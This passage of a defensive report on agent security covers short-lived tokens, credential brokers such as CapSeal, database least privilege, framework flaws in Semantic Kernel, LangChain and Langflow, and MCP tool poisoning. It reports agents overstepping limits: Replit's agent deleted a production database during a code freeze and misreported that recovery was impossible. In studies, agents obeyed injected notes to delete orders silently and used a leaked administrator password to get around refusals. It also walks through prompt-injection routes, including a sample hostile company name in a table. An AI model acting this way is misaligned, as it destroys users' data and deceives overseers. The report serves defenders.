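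Short lifetimes mainly help against theft, because a copied token soon becomes useless. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so the token alone is not enough. Neither protection does much to stop an agent from misusing a valid credential during its session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, well within the lifetime of a ten-minute token. A short lifetime might still have prevented the deletion, because the token in that unrelated file would probably have expired before the agent found it.

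### NIST's work on agent identity

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project that would apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems.

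In the proposal, Booth and colleagues asked reviewers about three unsettled questions: how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict, how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. They also limited the project to agents inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The support agent is within that scope, although the customers who write its tickets are outside the organisation.

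According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes them and invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's current term for AI.) Booth's post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

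Guidance on protecting tokens is more developed. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines in September, and Mascellino (2026) reports that it issued them jointly with CISA. Much of the technology for narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens already exists, so the harder problem for most companies will be deciding how little access each task needs.

### Brokers that keep the secret

A narrow token works only if the service can issue and enforce it. When a service offers only broad keys, a company can get a similar effect from a broker, a separate program that holds the key and makes requests for the agent. Jin and colleagues' CapSeal is a prototype of such a broker.

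The agent first asks CapSeal, the broker, for permission to take a type of action, such as issuing a refund. If the company's policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, a reference based on Hardy's capability. The handle works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. The agent then sends the handle with the request details. The broker checks the destination, the type of request, and the size and structure of the message, then adds the real key and contacts the service. It removes any credentials from the reply and records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering.

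Claude Code's placeholders also hide a key from the agent, but they restrict only which hosts receive it. CapSeal can restrict the request as well. Its structure check could confirm that a refund request contains an amount in the right format, but could not cap that amount at $40. The company would have to set that cap in the broker's policy.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent its credentials directly. When they prompted the agent to reveal the key to a web service, it did so in every trial with the direct set-ups and in none with CapSeal. The CapSeal result was close to inevitable, because an agent behind CapSeal has no key to reveal. With credentials for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, the agent leaked nothing in any of the three set-ups.

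The researchers also tried to make the agent use its credentials on forbidden hosts or for forbidden commands. No attempt succeeded on any of the three, so the test gives no evidence that CapSeal reduces misuse of a credential, which was the problem at PocketOS. Every legitimate task succeeded, and CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 to an SSH command.

CapSeal assumes that the operating system keeps the agent away from the broker's memory and files, and Jin and colleagues exclude attackers who have full administrative control of the machine. CapSeal also protects only the keys that a company moves into it, so a company that adopts a broker still has to search its machines for old copies of its keys and revoke them, including any created only to manage web domains.

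## What are the risks when an agent can query and change a database?

A database account can have much narrower permissions than the keys that many online services issue. PostgreSQL, a database system, can let an account read one table but not another, or only some of a table's rows. But people rarely start with such narrow accounts. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, set up nine systems from their vendors' quick-start guides, and most of the guides supplied an account that could do everything.

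The support agent needs some database access to look up customers, which creates three risks. It can read too much, such as every customer's phone number when the ticket concerns only one customer. It can change or delete too much, because a command that updates one account may differ from one that updates every account by a single condition. It can also treat text that someone stored in the database earlier as an instruction. Narrower permissions limit how much the agent can read, change or delete, but they don't stop it from reading malicious text in a record it is allowed to open.

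### Why network filters miss stored instructions

Many companies put a filter in front of their websites to block traffic that looks like an attack. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for Trend Micro, explains why this fails against stored instructions. A support ticket with an instruction in it consists of ordinary sentences, so the filter finds nothing to block and the site saves the ticket. The text becomes dangerous only when an agent reads it, perhaps weeks later, over the company's own database connection, which doesn't pass through the filter.

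A filter on outgoing traffic can miss stolen data leaving the database. In Park's main scenario, the agent posts login tokens from the production database in a public comment thread on a ticket. The agent contacts only the database and the ticket system, both of which it needs for its work, and the attacker reads the tokens on the company's own website. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) add in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that separating networks gives limited protection when one agent connects to several tool servers, because the agent itself can carry data between them.

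Parameterised queries do not stop malicious instructions stored in a database from reaching the model, because the database engine still returns the stored text. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious product description while summarising products and then deletes a table. The paper proposes controlling which data may flow into the prompt.

The large size of a database may not make useful data harder for an attacker to find. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested attacks on agents that write SQL, the standard language for database queries, and found no consistent relationship between the size of the database and the number of queries a successful attack needed.

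### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases, also publishes an MCP server that lets agents use them. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an attacker could steal private data through this server by sending a message as a customer. In their example, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to fetch private data from elsewhere in the database and write it into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

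The database in the demonstration used row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table, such as letting customers see only their own tickets, and applies it to each query. These rules don't apply to Supabase's service role, which is meant for trusted back-end programs, so queries under that role can return every row. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' explanation that Cursor connected under the service role while reading messages from customers. The agent could therefore read a private table that the attacker could not open directly.

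Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that its server does not bypass row-level security and that no customer had reported a leak through it, but concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The distinction is technically correct, but even perfect row-level rules do not protect customers' records if a company connects the agent under a role exempt from those rules.

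Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model to ignore any commands inside them, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is now to keep agents away from production data and use development databases or anonymised copies instead. That is sensible for a developer testing an app, but a support agent needs access to real customer data to be useful.

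The server also has a read-only mode, which Supabase recommends but does not turn on by default. It runs the agent's SQL under a read-only PostgreSQL account and disables the other tools that make changes. This should block the final step of the demonstration, in which the agent writes the stolen data into a ticket. But the agent could still read the private data and might send it out through another tool. Supabase says prompt injection remains its biggest concern even in this mode.

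A tool server labelled read-only may still allow changes. Park describes a PostgreSQL tool server, distributed as a ready-made container, that was advertised as read-only but had a flaw that let changes through. By the time Park's team reported the problem in January 2026, the flaw had been public for more than a year and users had downloaded the container over 100,000 times. Docker removed it from its public library shortly afterwards. A read-only database account is safer than a tool server that tries to recognise and reject changes, because the database itself refuses them.

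### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building apps by describing them, deleted the production database of an app that the business community SaaStr was developing. No attacker was involved. According to SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty, even though SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. As at PocketOS, written rules did not stop an agent that had working access.

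The agent then wrongly told SaaStr that nobody could restore the data. Replit had backups, and SaaStr eventually recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes the app as a demonstration and puts the loss at around 100 hours of work.

At the time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. SaaStr had not realised this, and calls it the biggest of the five issues it lists. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reproduces. Within 72 hours, he announced separate databases for development and production.

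According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent can change the development database but can only read the production one, through a replica, a continuously updated read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the database's structure to production. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval.

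This separation would very probably have prevented the deletion at SaaStr. A destructive change can still reach production if the user approves it without understanding it. For example, when a column is renamed, the user has to confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the data. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages, so an app connected to an outside database needs its own protection.

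### Free-form SQL or fixed operations

An agent that writes its own SQL can answer questions that developers didn't foresee, such as which customers paid twice in March after switching plans. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical agent of this kind. It chooses the databases and tables, writes a query, analyses the results with Python code, and revises the query and code until it considers the answer good enough. Such an agent can also run any SQL its database account permits, and each round can bring more stored text into the prompt.

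With a fixed operation, a developer writes the query in advance and leaves blanks for values. The support agent could have one that returns a customer's invoices for a given month. The model supplies only the values, so it cannot use this operation to delete a table or read staff salaries. But *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* points out that developers have to predict every kind of data the agent will need. The operation also returns stored text unchanged, as a free-form query would.

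Developers still have to decide which parameters the model may set. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Stochastic Deputy*, using data from a hotel-management system. In each run, an agent worked on one hotel for a user who was entitled to see three. One version of the reservations tool let the agent supply a hotel number and checked it against the user's access rights. When the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, agents requested them in 26 of 41 runs, and the tool supplied them every time. The check worked correctly, but it allowed access to all three hotels when the task required only one.

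Another version took the hotel number from the session instead of leaving a blank for it, so no call to the tool could name another hotel. In 12 of 56 runs, however, agents that also had a shell leaked data by altering the file that recorded which hotels the session covered. The company's real system takes this information from a signed login token, which an agent cannot rewrite in the same way. The protection from a fixed operation therefore depends on what the agent can do through its other channels.

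A standing instruction in the prompt not to fetch the other hotel's figures also helped. Claude Opus 5 fetched them in all 18 runs without the instruction and in none of the 18 runs with it. Baig and colleagues do not count the instruction as a security boundary because it depends on the model. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested never tried to fetch the figures, even without the instruction.

Models that write SQL also have difficulty following access rules. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added user roles to standard text-to-SQL tests. Many models that had scored well with unrestricted access did much worse, because their queries frequently broke the rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) examines the use of a second model to check each query before it runs. This check may catch some mistakes, but the database can enforce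 the same limits on tables and columns without interpreting anyone's intentions.

### How much narrower accounts help

Kaya and colleagues measured what happens when agents make mistakes under different accounts. They built an artificial shop with live and staging data and gave four small open models 12 kinds of task, such as freeing disk space or summarising support notes. They compared the quick-start accounts with least-privilege accounts, which could still change rows but generally could not delete or empty whole tables. Kafka's least-privilege account also blocked the deletion of individual records. The figures below are shares of 432 runs for each system and account.

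| System | Any protected rows lost, quick-start account | Any protected rows lost, least privilege | Original rows lost, quick-start account | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Kafka (message streams) | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey (a fast key-value store) | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

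The columns for "any protected rows" include a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the original. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the narrower account mostly protected this copy and did almost nothing for the original rows. On Kafka and Valkey, it blocked the operations that had caused nearly all the damage. Valkey's starting figure is high partly because the test put live data where every new connection begins.

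Agents sometimes found another way to do the same harm. In the disk-space task, when the database refused to delete or empty a table, the agent deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 paired runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

About half of PostgreSQL's losses of original rows came from a task that involved summarising support notes. One note told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not to mention it. On the four systems that use SQL most directly, agents that read this note followed it in 35% to 48% of runs. A read-only account would have blocked those deletions without interfering with the task, which required no changes to the database. The least-privilege accounts permitted deletion because they had to serve every task in the test. This is a good reason to set permissions for each task rather than for the agent as a whole.

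Least privilege fails if the agent can read the password to a more powerful account. Kaya and colleagues had also left an administrator's password in an ordinary table. Among the runs with least-privilege accounts, agents saw the password in 106 and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the user had requested but the database had refused. In other runs, agents tried to guess their way into administrator accounts but failed.

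Companies should not rely on the agent to report what it did. At least 20% of the runs that caused damage ended without a usable account of the damage, usually because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the data before and after a run.

These rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models, which the study did not include. The differences for any single system are also uncertain because the study used only about a dozen kinds of task. The researchers make a database tool themselves, though they published their records and registered their main tests in advance. The mechanisms are more convincing than the percentages, since an account with permission to delete rows will allow a mistaken deletion whichever model requests it.

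A separate test supports the same point. It used no model and ran scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and the related MariaDB. Least-privilege accounts blocked all 12 deletions of tables and other objects that would otherwise have caused permanent loss, but only 3 of 12 mass deletions of rows and none of 6 mass updates. A list of forbidden statements did better on mass deletions and updates, although the researchers had written the list alongside the mistakes. Neither control stopped a staging clean-up that ran against live data, because the account was allowed to run every statement in it. Separate accounts for staging and production would have stopped it.

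### Controls inside the database

The basic control is the role, a named set of permissions that a company can give to one or more accounts. The support agent could use one role to look up customers and another, on a separate connection, to correct an address. The look-up connection can be read-only, and ideally it goes to a replica so that a badly written query does not slow down the live database.

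Roles usually control access to whole tables, and Park argues that they fail against agents for this reason. That is true of a simple grant on a table, but row-level security and views can restrict access to parts of a table. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The company can create one that shows only certain rows and columns, then let the agent's account read the view but not the underlying table.

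Baig and colleagues compared database views with a filter in the application's code. Code that bypasses the filter can read every hotel's data, but the database returns an error if code tries to bypass the views. In their measurements, the views were also faster for users with many hotels. At 20 hotels, a query took about 1.5 seconds with the views and 10.1 seconds with the filter. They attribute the slow result to a missing index, so other companies may see a smaller difference.

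Restrictions have to cover every table that a query combines. In the hotel system, a query for one hotel's reservations might also fetch guests' details from a shared customer table. In one such link between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record belonging to a different hotel, and every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a phone number. Filtering only the reservations would not have protected those details.

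Limits on query output reduce the exposure of data the agent is still allowed to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats limiting the amount of data returned to the model and removing sensitive fields as part of least privilege. A cap of 20 rows per query makes it harder to copy a whole table by accident, but an agent can repeat the query for the next 20, so the total rows per session should be capped too.

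The software can test a change before making it permanent by using a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or cancels as a whole. It runs the statement, counts the affected rows and cancels. If a request to correct one address would alter 4,000 rows, something is wrong. This dry run does not work for every statement. Kaya and colleagues found that PostgreSQL and SQLite restored a deleted table when they cancelled the transaction, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent, so a dry run on those systems would destroy the table.

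A disposable copy of the database, such as Replit's migrated preview, is safer for larger changes because the agent can break it without affecting customers. But a full copy of production contains the same private records and any hostile instructions stored in the original. Replacing names and phone numbers deals with the privacy problem but may leave those instructions in free-text fields.

### Four customers and two roles

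Suppose the subscription company has only four customers, and the last one chose its company name with bad intentions.

| ID | Company name | Phone | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Alder Books | 555-0101 | Basic |
| 102 | Birch Café | 555-0102 | Premium |
| 103 | Cedar Tools | 555-0103 | Premium |
| 104 | Text telling AI assistants to reveal other customers' phone numbers | 555-0104 | Basic |

Suppose customer 104 opens a ticket to ask which plan it is on. With the broad role, the support agent can read and change the whole table, and row-level security does not apply. The narrow role only lets the agent read a view containing the ID, company name and plan of the customer whose login opened the ticket.

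| What the agent tries | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer 104's plan | Basic | Basic |
| List all customers | Four rows | One row, for customer 104 |
| Read everyone's phone number | Four numbers | Refused |
| Move everyone to the Basic plan | Two customers lose Premium | Refused |
| Delete the table | The table is gone | Refused |
| Read customer 104's company name | The hostile text enters the prompt | The hostile text enters the prompt |

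The narrow role limits what the model can reveal from this table to customer 104's own name and plan, even if the model follows the hostile text. It doesn't keep that text from reaching the model.

As with the narrow refund token, the customer's identity must come from the login, not the model. The company's software can record the customer's ID on the database connection before the agent uses it, but Baig and colleagues warn that a MySQL account can change such a setting at any time. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock the setting until the connection closes. On MySQL, combining the narrow role with fixed operations is therefore safer than letting the agent write its own SQL. The software must also clear the ID before reusing a connection, or the agent may retrieve the previous customer's records while handling the next customer's ticket.

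Some jobs need more than one customer's data. An agent writing a weekly report on complaints has to read every ticket, including any that contain hostile instructions, so it can't use a role limited to one customer. The company could run that job under a separate read-only role that covers tickets but not phone numbers or payment records, and send the report only to staff.

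## Why can an agent framework itself become an entry point?

The narrow database role works only if the company's software records the right customer on the connection. Many companies build that software on an agent framework, a library such as LangChain or Microsoft's Semantic Kernel that supplies ready-made parts of a harness. A flaw in a framework can expose every product built on it. It can also let an attacker get around the permissions a company has set, because framework tools often run inside the harness process, which may hold the database password, the billing key and every customer's conversations.

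### From the model's text to running code

Suppose the support agent is checking whether other customers on the Premium plan have reported double charges. The model outputs a call to search old tickets, with the plan's name as an argument, and the framework carries out the steps below. These steps are safe as long as the argument is just a plan name, but a hostile ticket can lead the model to supply something else.

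| Step | What the framework does | What can go wrong if it trusts the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Finds the tool's name and arguments in the reply | A parser that evaluates the reply as code runs whatever is in it |
| Filling in arguments | Hands the values to the tool | An attacker chooses the file or web address that the tool uses |
| Applying templates | Inserts values into prepared text | Some template languages can run code |
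| Loading saved objects | Rebuilds yesterday's conversation from storage | Stored text comes back as a working part of the program |
| Running functions | Carries out the request | The function acts with all the rights of the harness |

The fix is similar to a parameterised query. The model cannot separate instructions from data, but ordinary code handles its output, and programmers can write that code to treat a plan name as data whatever it contains.

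### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In May, Microsoft (2026) described two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, both already fixed. One was in the Python version, in a component that searches records held in memory. To narrow a search, the framework pasted the model's argument into a line of Python code and ran it. The developers had added a check for forbidden names, but Microsoft's researchers found a way past it. In their demonstration, a single prompt to a hotel-finding agent started a program on the computer running the agent. An attacker needed some way to influence the agent's input, and the agent's search tool had to use this component with the default settings.

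Version 1.39.4 relies mainly on lists of what a search filter may contain, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It accepts simple elements, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and only approved functions.

The other flaw affected the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Semantic Kernel has a tool that runs the model's code in an isolated cloud sandbox, with a helper function that copies files from the sandbox to the host machine. The developers had accidentally labelled this helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An attacker could therefore, without breaking the sandbox, have the agent write a program inside it and copy that program to a place on the host where it would later run.

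Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0 and added a check that the destination is in a permitted folder. The upload functions in both Python and .NET had the reverse problem and could copy private files from the host into the sandbox. The new protection for uploads is optional, so upgrading may not turn it on.

Microsoft's official record of the search flaw dates from 10 March, two months before the post explained it. Upgrading fixes the flaw but does not show whether anyone exploited it earlier. Microsoft advises companies to examine the host's activity for the whole time the vulnerable version was installed. If they find anything suspicious, they should replace every credential the agent could reach.

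### Saved data in LangChain

The LangChain flaw, disclosed in December 2025, involved data that a program itself had saved. LangChain labels its own objects when it saves them, so that it can rebuild them later. The saving functions did not check whether ordinary data contained the same label, so an attacker who got the label into that data could make LangChain rebuild it as a genuine object.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The attacker could obtain keys and passwords from environment variables, because LangChain loaded them on request by default. They could also create certain LangChain objects with settings they chose, and some of those objects contact the network or use files as soon as they are created. The most common route was through the model's reply, which carries extra fields alongside its text.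 A prompt injection can influence those fields, and some streaming functions save and reload them automatically, so a developer who loaded only data from their own program could still be exposed.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the flaw. By default, LangChain now also rebuilds only objects on an approved list, loads secrets only if the developer asks for them, and blocks a template language that can run code. These changes break some existing programs, which may be why the looser defaults lasted so long. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a matching flaw in LangChain's JavaScript library. Cyata, whose researcher reported the Python flaw, stresses that it was in LangChain's core package, so a company could not avoid it by leaving out optional add-ons.

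### A web page that could reach the developer's computer

AutoGen Studio is a visual tool for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a Microsoft Research framework. In June, Microsoft (2026) explained how a hostile web page could have used it to run programs on a developer's computer. The attack combined three weaknesses in a control interface that starts tool servers.

The interface accepted only connections that appeared to come from the same computer. That stops a hostile site open in a person's browser, but not a page opened by an agent running on that computer. The login code skipped the interface because its designers expected the interface to do its own check, but nobody had written that check. The interface also started any program named in the request.

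The agent only had to open the page for a script in it to carry out the rest of the attack. Even a model that ignored every hostile instruction it read would not have protected a user who asked it to summarise that page. Microsoft acknowledges that its prompt injection detector can catch text that steers an agent to such a page, but cannot intercept the script.

The flaw never reached a release on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. It exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its development code during a limited period. The interface now requires the same login as the rest of the product, and the server stores the launch settings instead of taking them from the connection request.

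### How common these flaws are

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. They found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and 19 of those flaws let an attacker run code remotely. They then tested 51 applications that might be affected and successfully attacked 17.

Later studies mostly tested finished agents. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 new high-risk flaws in 14 of them. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 applications with 998 tools between them and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 applications. Of these, 302 appeared only when the agent used several tools in sequence, so testing each tool alone would have missed them. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 new flaws, in 16 of 20 agents, that let an attacker exhaust the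 computer's resources. These results suggest that a popular open-source agent probably has at least one serious unreported flaw. The totals do not show whether agents are getting worse, because each team searched for different flaws with a different tool.

Many flaws in agent frameworks don't involve the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 published flaws in 230 open-source components and found only 41 where an attack had to involve the model. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. Seven involved database queries, seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, and the rest arose when software displayed or parsed the model's output. The 41 were unusually serious, with just over half rated critical.

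Shen, Dai and colleagues found a much higher share in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, where they classed 82 of 221 flaws in 50 agent applications as specific to agents. The samples probably explain the gap, since Ma and colleagues included general machine-learning libraries and left out unclear cases. In both studies, though, most flaws were ones that any web application can have, such as missing permission checks, so a company that prepares only for prompt injection will overlook them.

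### Why filters keep failing

Shen and colleagues found that the most common cause, behind 52 of the 221 flaws, was software that passed the model's output straight to a tool. Developers tried to fix 159 of the 221, and 116 of those fixes worked, including 12 that depend on users configuring the software correctly. In 24 of the 43 failed fixes, the developers had filtered out dangerous input but missed some forms of it.

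LangChain's PALChain module answered arithmetic and logic questions by running Python code that the model wrote. After a researcher reported in 2023 that an attacker could misuse it, the developers blocked certain operations. They also blocked the others that researchers went on to find, but eventually accepted that no list of forbidden operations could guarantee safety and moved the module to a package marked experimental. Semantic Kernel's search filter relied on the same kind of list and failed in the same way three years later.

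A list of permitted operations is safer but does not suit every tool. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run the programs it writes to test them, and some of those programs may legitimately need to delete files. For a tool like that, isolation works better than filtering.

Sometimes the system that receives the model's output can enforce the limit. Ma and colleagues describe a flaw in LlamaIndex, another framework, in which a query written by the model could create files on the server. An AI repair agent tried to fix it by rejecting queries that contained certain words, which also blocked harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers had fixed it with the database's own permission mechanism, which blocks the dangerous operation however the query is worded. The study tested 20 combinations of agent and model, which on average correctly repaired only 25.8% of the 41 flaws. The models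 included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, so newer ones may do better.

Some developers leave the problem to their users. Shen and colleagues quote a developer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, on a flaw that let users run Python code. The developer argued that even a sandbox would not be enough and that administrators should not let clients execute code. That position is defensible if the administrator controls who can log in, but Langflow's defaults undermined that control. Trent (2026) reports in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that automatic login was on by default and gave a full administrator session to anyone who requested one, even without an account. After an earlier fix, Langflow still issued these sessions but made them shorter.

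IBM announced that flaw in October, along with another that let attackers run code without an account. Langflow 1.13.0 fixes both, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). IBM had announced three others in August. One of them, described in Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), was in the code that evaluates templates and let a logged-in user bypass a setting meant to disable custom components. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were exploiting yet another Langflow flaw, which required no account.

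### Safer handling of model output

Microsoft's rule is to treat every argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Strict types help. The support company can define the plan field in its ticket search as a choice between Basic and Premium, and a refund as a number with a maximum, so the framework rejects anything else before the tool runs. A type that accepts any text gives much less protection, since the city in the hotel search was also text. The tool has to pass free text along as data and never build code from it.

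The company should also turn off code execution wherever the agent does not need it, and check which functions the framework offers to the model. Comparing that list with the tools the developers meant to offer would have exposed the mislabelled helper in Semantic Kernel. Scanners can find some of these mistakes before deployment. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) presents one that examines an agent's code, stored credentials and tool-server settings. In a small test of 22 samples, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms.

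Some flaws will remain, but running each tool as a separate process under its own operating-system account keeps an attacker who takes over the ticket search from reaching the billing key. Developers in Shen and colleagues' sample used isolation for only two flaws and filtering for 93. Microsoft similarly recommends running agents that browse the web under a different account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine.

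Control interfaces need a login even when they accept connections only from the same computer. An interface that starts tool servers should also have a list of the programs it may start.

The company also has to know which framework versions it runs, including copies bundled with other products. Microsoft warns that standard inventory tools may miss Python packages, so defenders should also search running processes and files. The versions to look for, for the flaws described here, are listed below.

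| Software | What the flaw allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, Python | Running code through a search | 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel, .NET | Writing files to the host | 1.71.0 |
| LangChain core, Python | Reading secrets through saved data | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| LangChain core, JavaScript | Reading secrets through saved data | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 |
| Langflow | Administrator access and running code without an account | 1.13.0 |
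| AutoGen Studio | Starting programs from a web page | Development code only; never in a PyPI release |

An upgrade may leave an attacker's changes in place. Ruflo, a platform that runs groups of Codex and Claude Code agents, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that it let attackers without an account run code, read stored conversations and keys, and alter what the agents remembered. Ruflo released a fix with locked-down default settings within 24 hours, but altered memories can survive it. The recommended response is to replace the keys, check the agents' memory for tampering and rebuild the containers from a clean copy. Without that check, a support agent with a false note in its memory about one customer's refund rights could keep paying that customer after the upgrade.

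## What do external tool servers and screen control add?

A company can inspect and upgrade the framework tools it runs itself. An external tool server is a separate program, usually written by someone else and sometimes running on their computers, and its owner can change it at any time. Most agents reach such servers through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits.

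### How a call travels through MCP

Suppose the subscription company adds the help-desk vendor's search tool so its support agent can look up how other tickets about double charges ended. MCP divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the agent, here the support agent's harness. The client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with the server, which is the vendor's program.

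The client first retrieves the list of available tools from the server, and the host adds their names, plain-language descriptions and argument formats to the tool list in the prompt. When the model requests a search, the client passes the call to the server, which runs the search and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes such tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically.

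A local tool server runs as a process on the same machine as the agent. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that many local servers inherit all the agent's operating system privileges and run without isolation. A remote server runs on the vendor's machines, where the company using the agent cannot inspect or confine it. The company controls only what it sends to the server and what it does with the reply.

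### Why a tool description can steer the agent

An MCP tool's description goes into the prompt, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool and what to send. Documentation for an ordinary library, by contrast, has no effect on what the library does. An honest vendor might write that the agent should search before answering billing questions, but a dishonest one could add that every search must include the customer's phone number. Because the host loads the description in advance, the text can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

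*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could make an agent send out a user's entire WhatsApp history. The paper also cites MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, now a very old model.

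Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has also let servers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Under that month's specification, clients are to distrust these labels unless they trust the server. A host that skips approval for every tool labelled read-only effectively lets the tool's author decide which calls a person will review.

### Four surfaces and a description that changes

Acharya and Gupta sort 23 kinds of attack into four surfaces, based on the part of the system each attack exploits. The examples below apply these surfaces to the support agent.

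| Surface | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Descriptions, argument formats and results | A search result contains an instruction to the agent |
| Transport | Messages between client and server | Someone copies a refund request and sends it again |
| Server | The server's code, login checks and dependencies | The search tool's description changes after the company approves it |
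| Composition | Several servers or agents working together | Customer details from the database server end up in a search on the vendor's server |

Researchers call a change to a tool after its approval a rug pull. The company might review the search tool in March and find nothing wrong. In June, the vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, might add a request for the customer's payment history to the tool's description. If the host recorded its approval only under the tool's name, the new text enters the prompt without review. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered approvals applies almost exactly to this case.

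The host can store a fingerprint of the approved description and argument format, then ask for approval again if either changes. This doesn't detect changes to the tool's code that leave both the same. With a local server, the company can also pin the code to a specific version, but with a remote one it has to rely on the vendor.

Acharya and Gupta compared three MCP benchmarks and found that only one tests changes after approval, and only partly. None of the 12 published defences they examined covered more than 34% of their attack list. They put their own combined design's coverage at 91%, but this figure is theoretical and doesn't show how many real attacks the design would stop.

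### Skills and plug-ins as part of the supply chain

A server can become malicious without its developer's involvement. Acharya and Gupta describe attackers compromising a library that the server uses, which changes the server's behaviour without changing its own code. An attacker can also claim the name of an abandoned package. Anyone who then installs or updates the package by name gets the attacker's version.

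Packaged skills and plug-ins create similar risks. A skill is typically a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to the task. A plug-in may bundle skills with tool servers and settings. Installing either can add text that steers the model and code that runs with the user's access.

A reviewer has to consider what an agent would do after reading a skill, given every other tool it has, so a skill isn't necessarily safer than a program just because most of it is readable prose. An automatic update can also make the review out of date. Companies can reduce the risk by installing skills from their own reviewed copies and treating each update as a new package.

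### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

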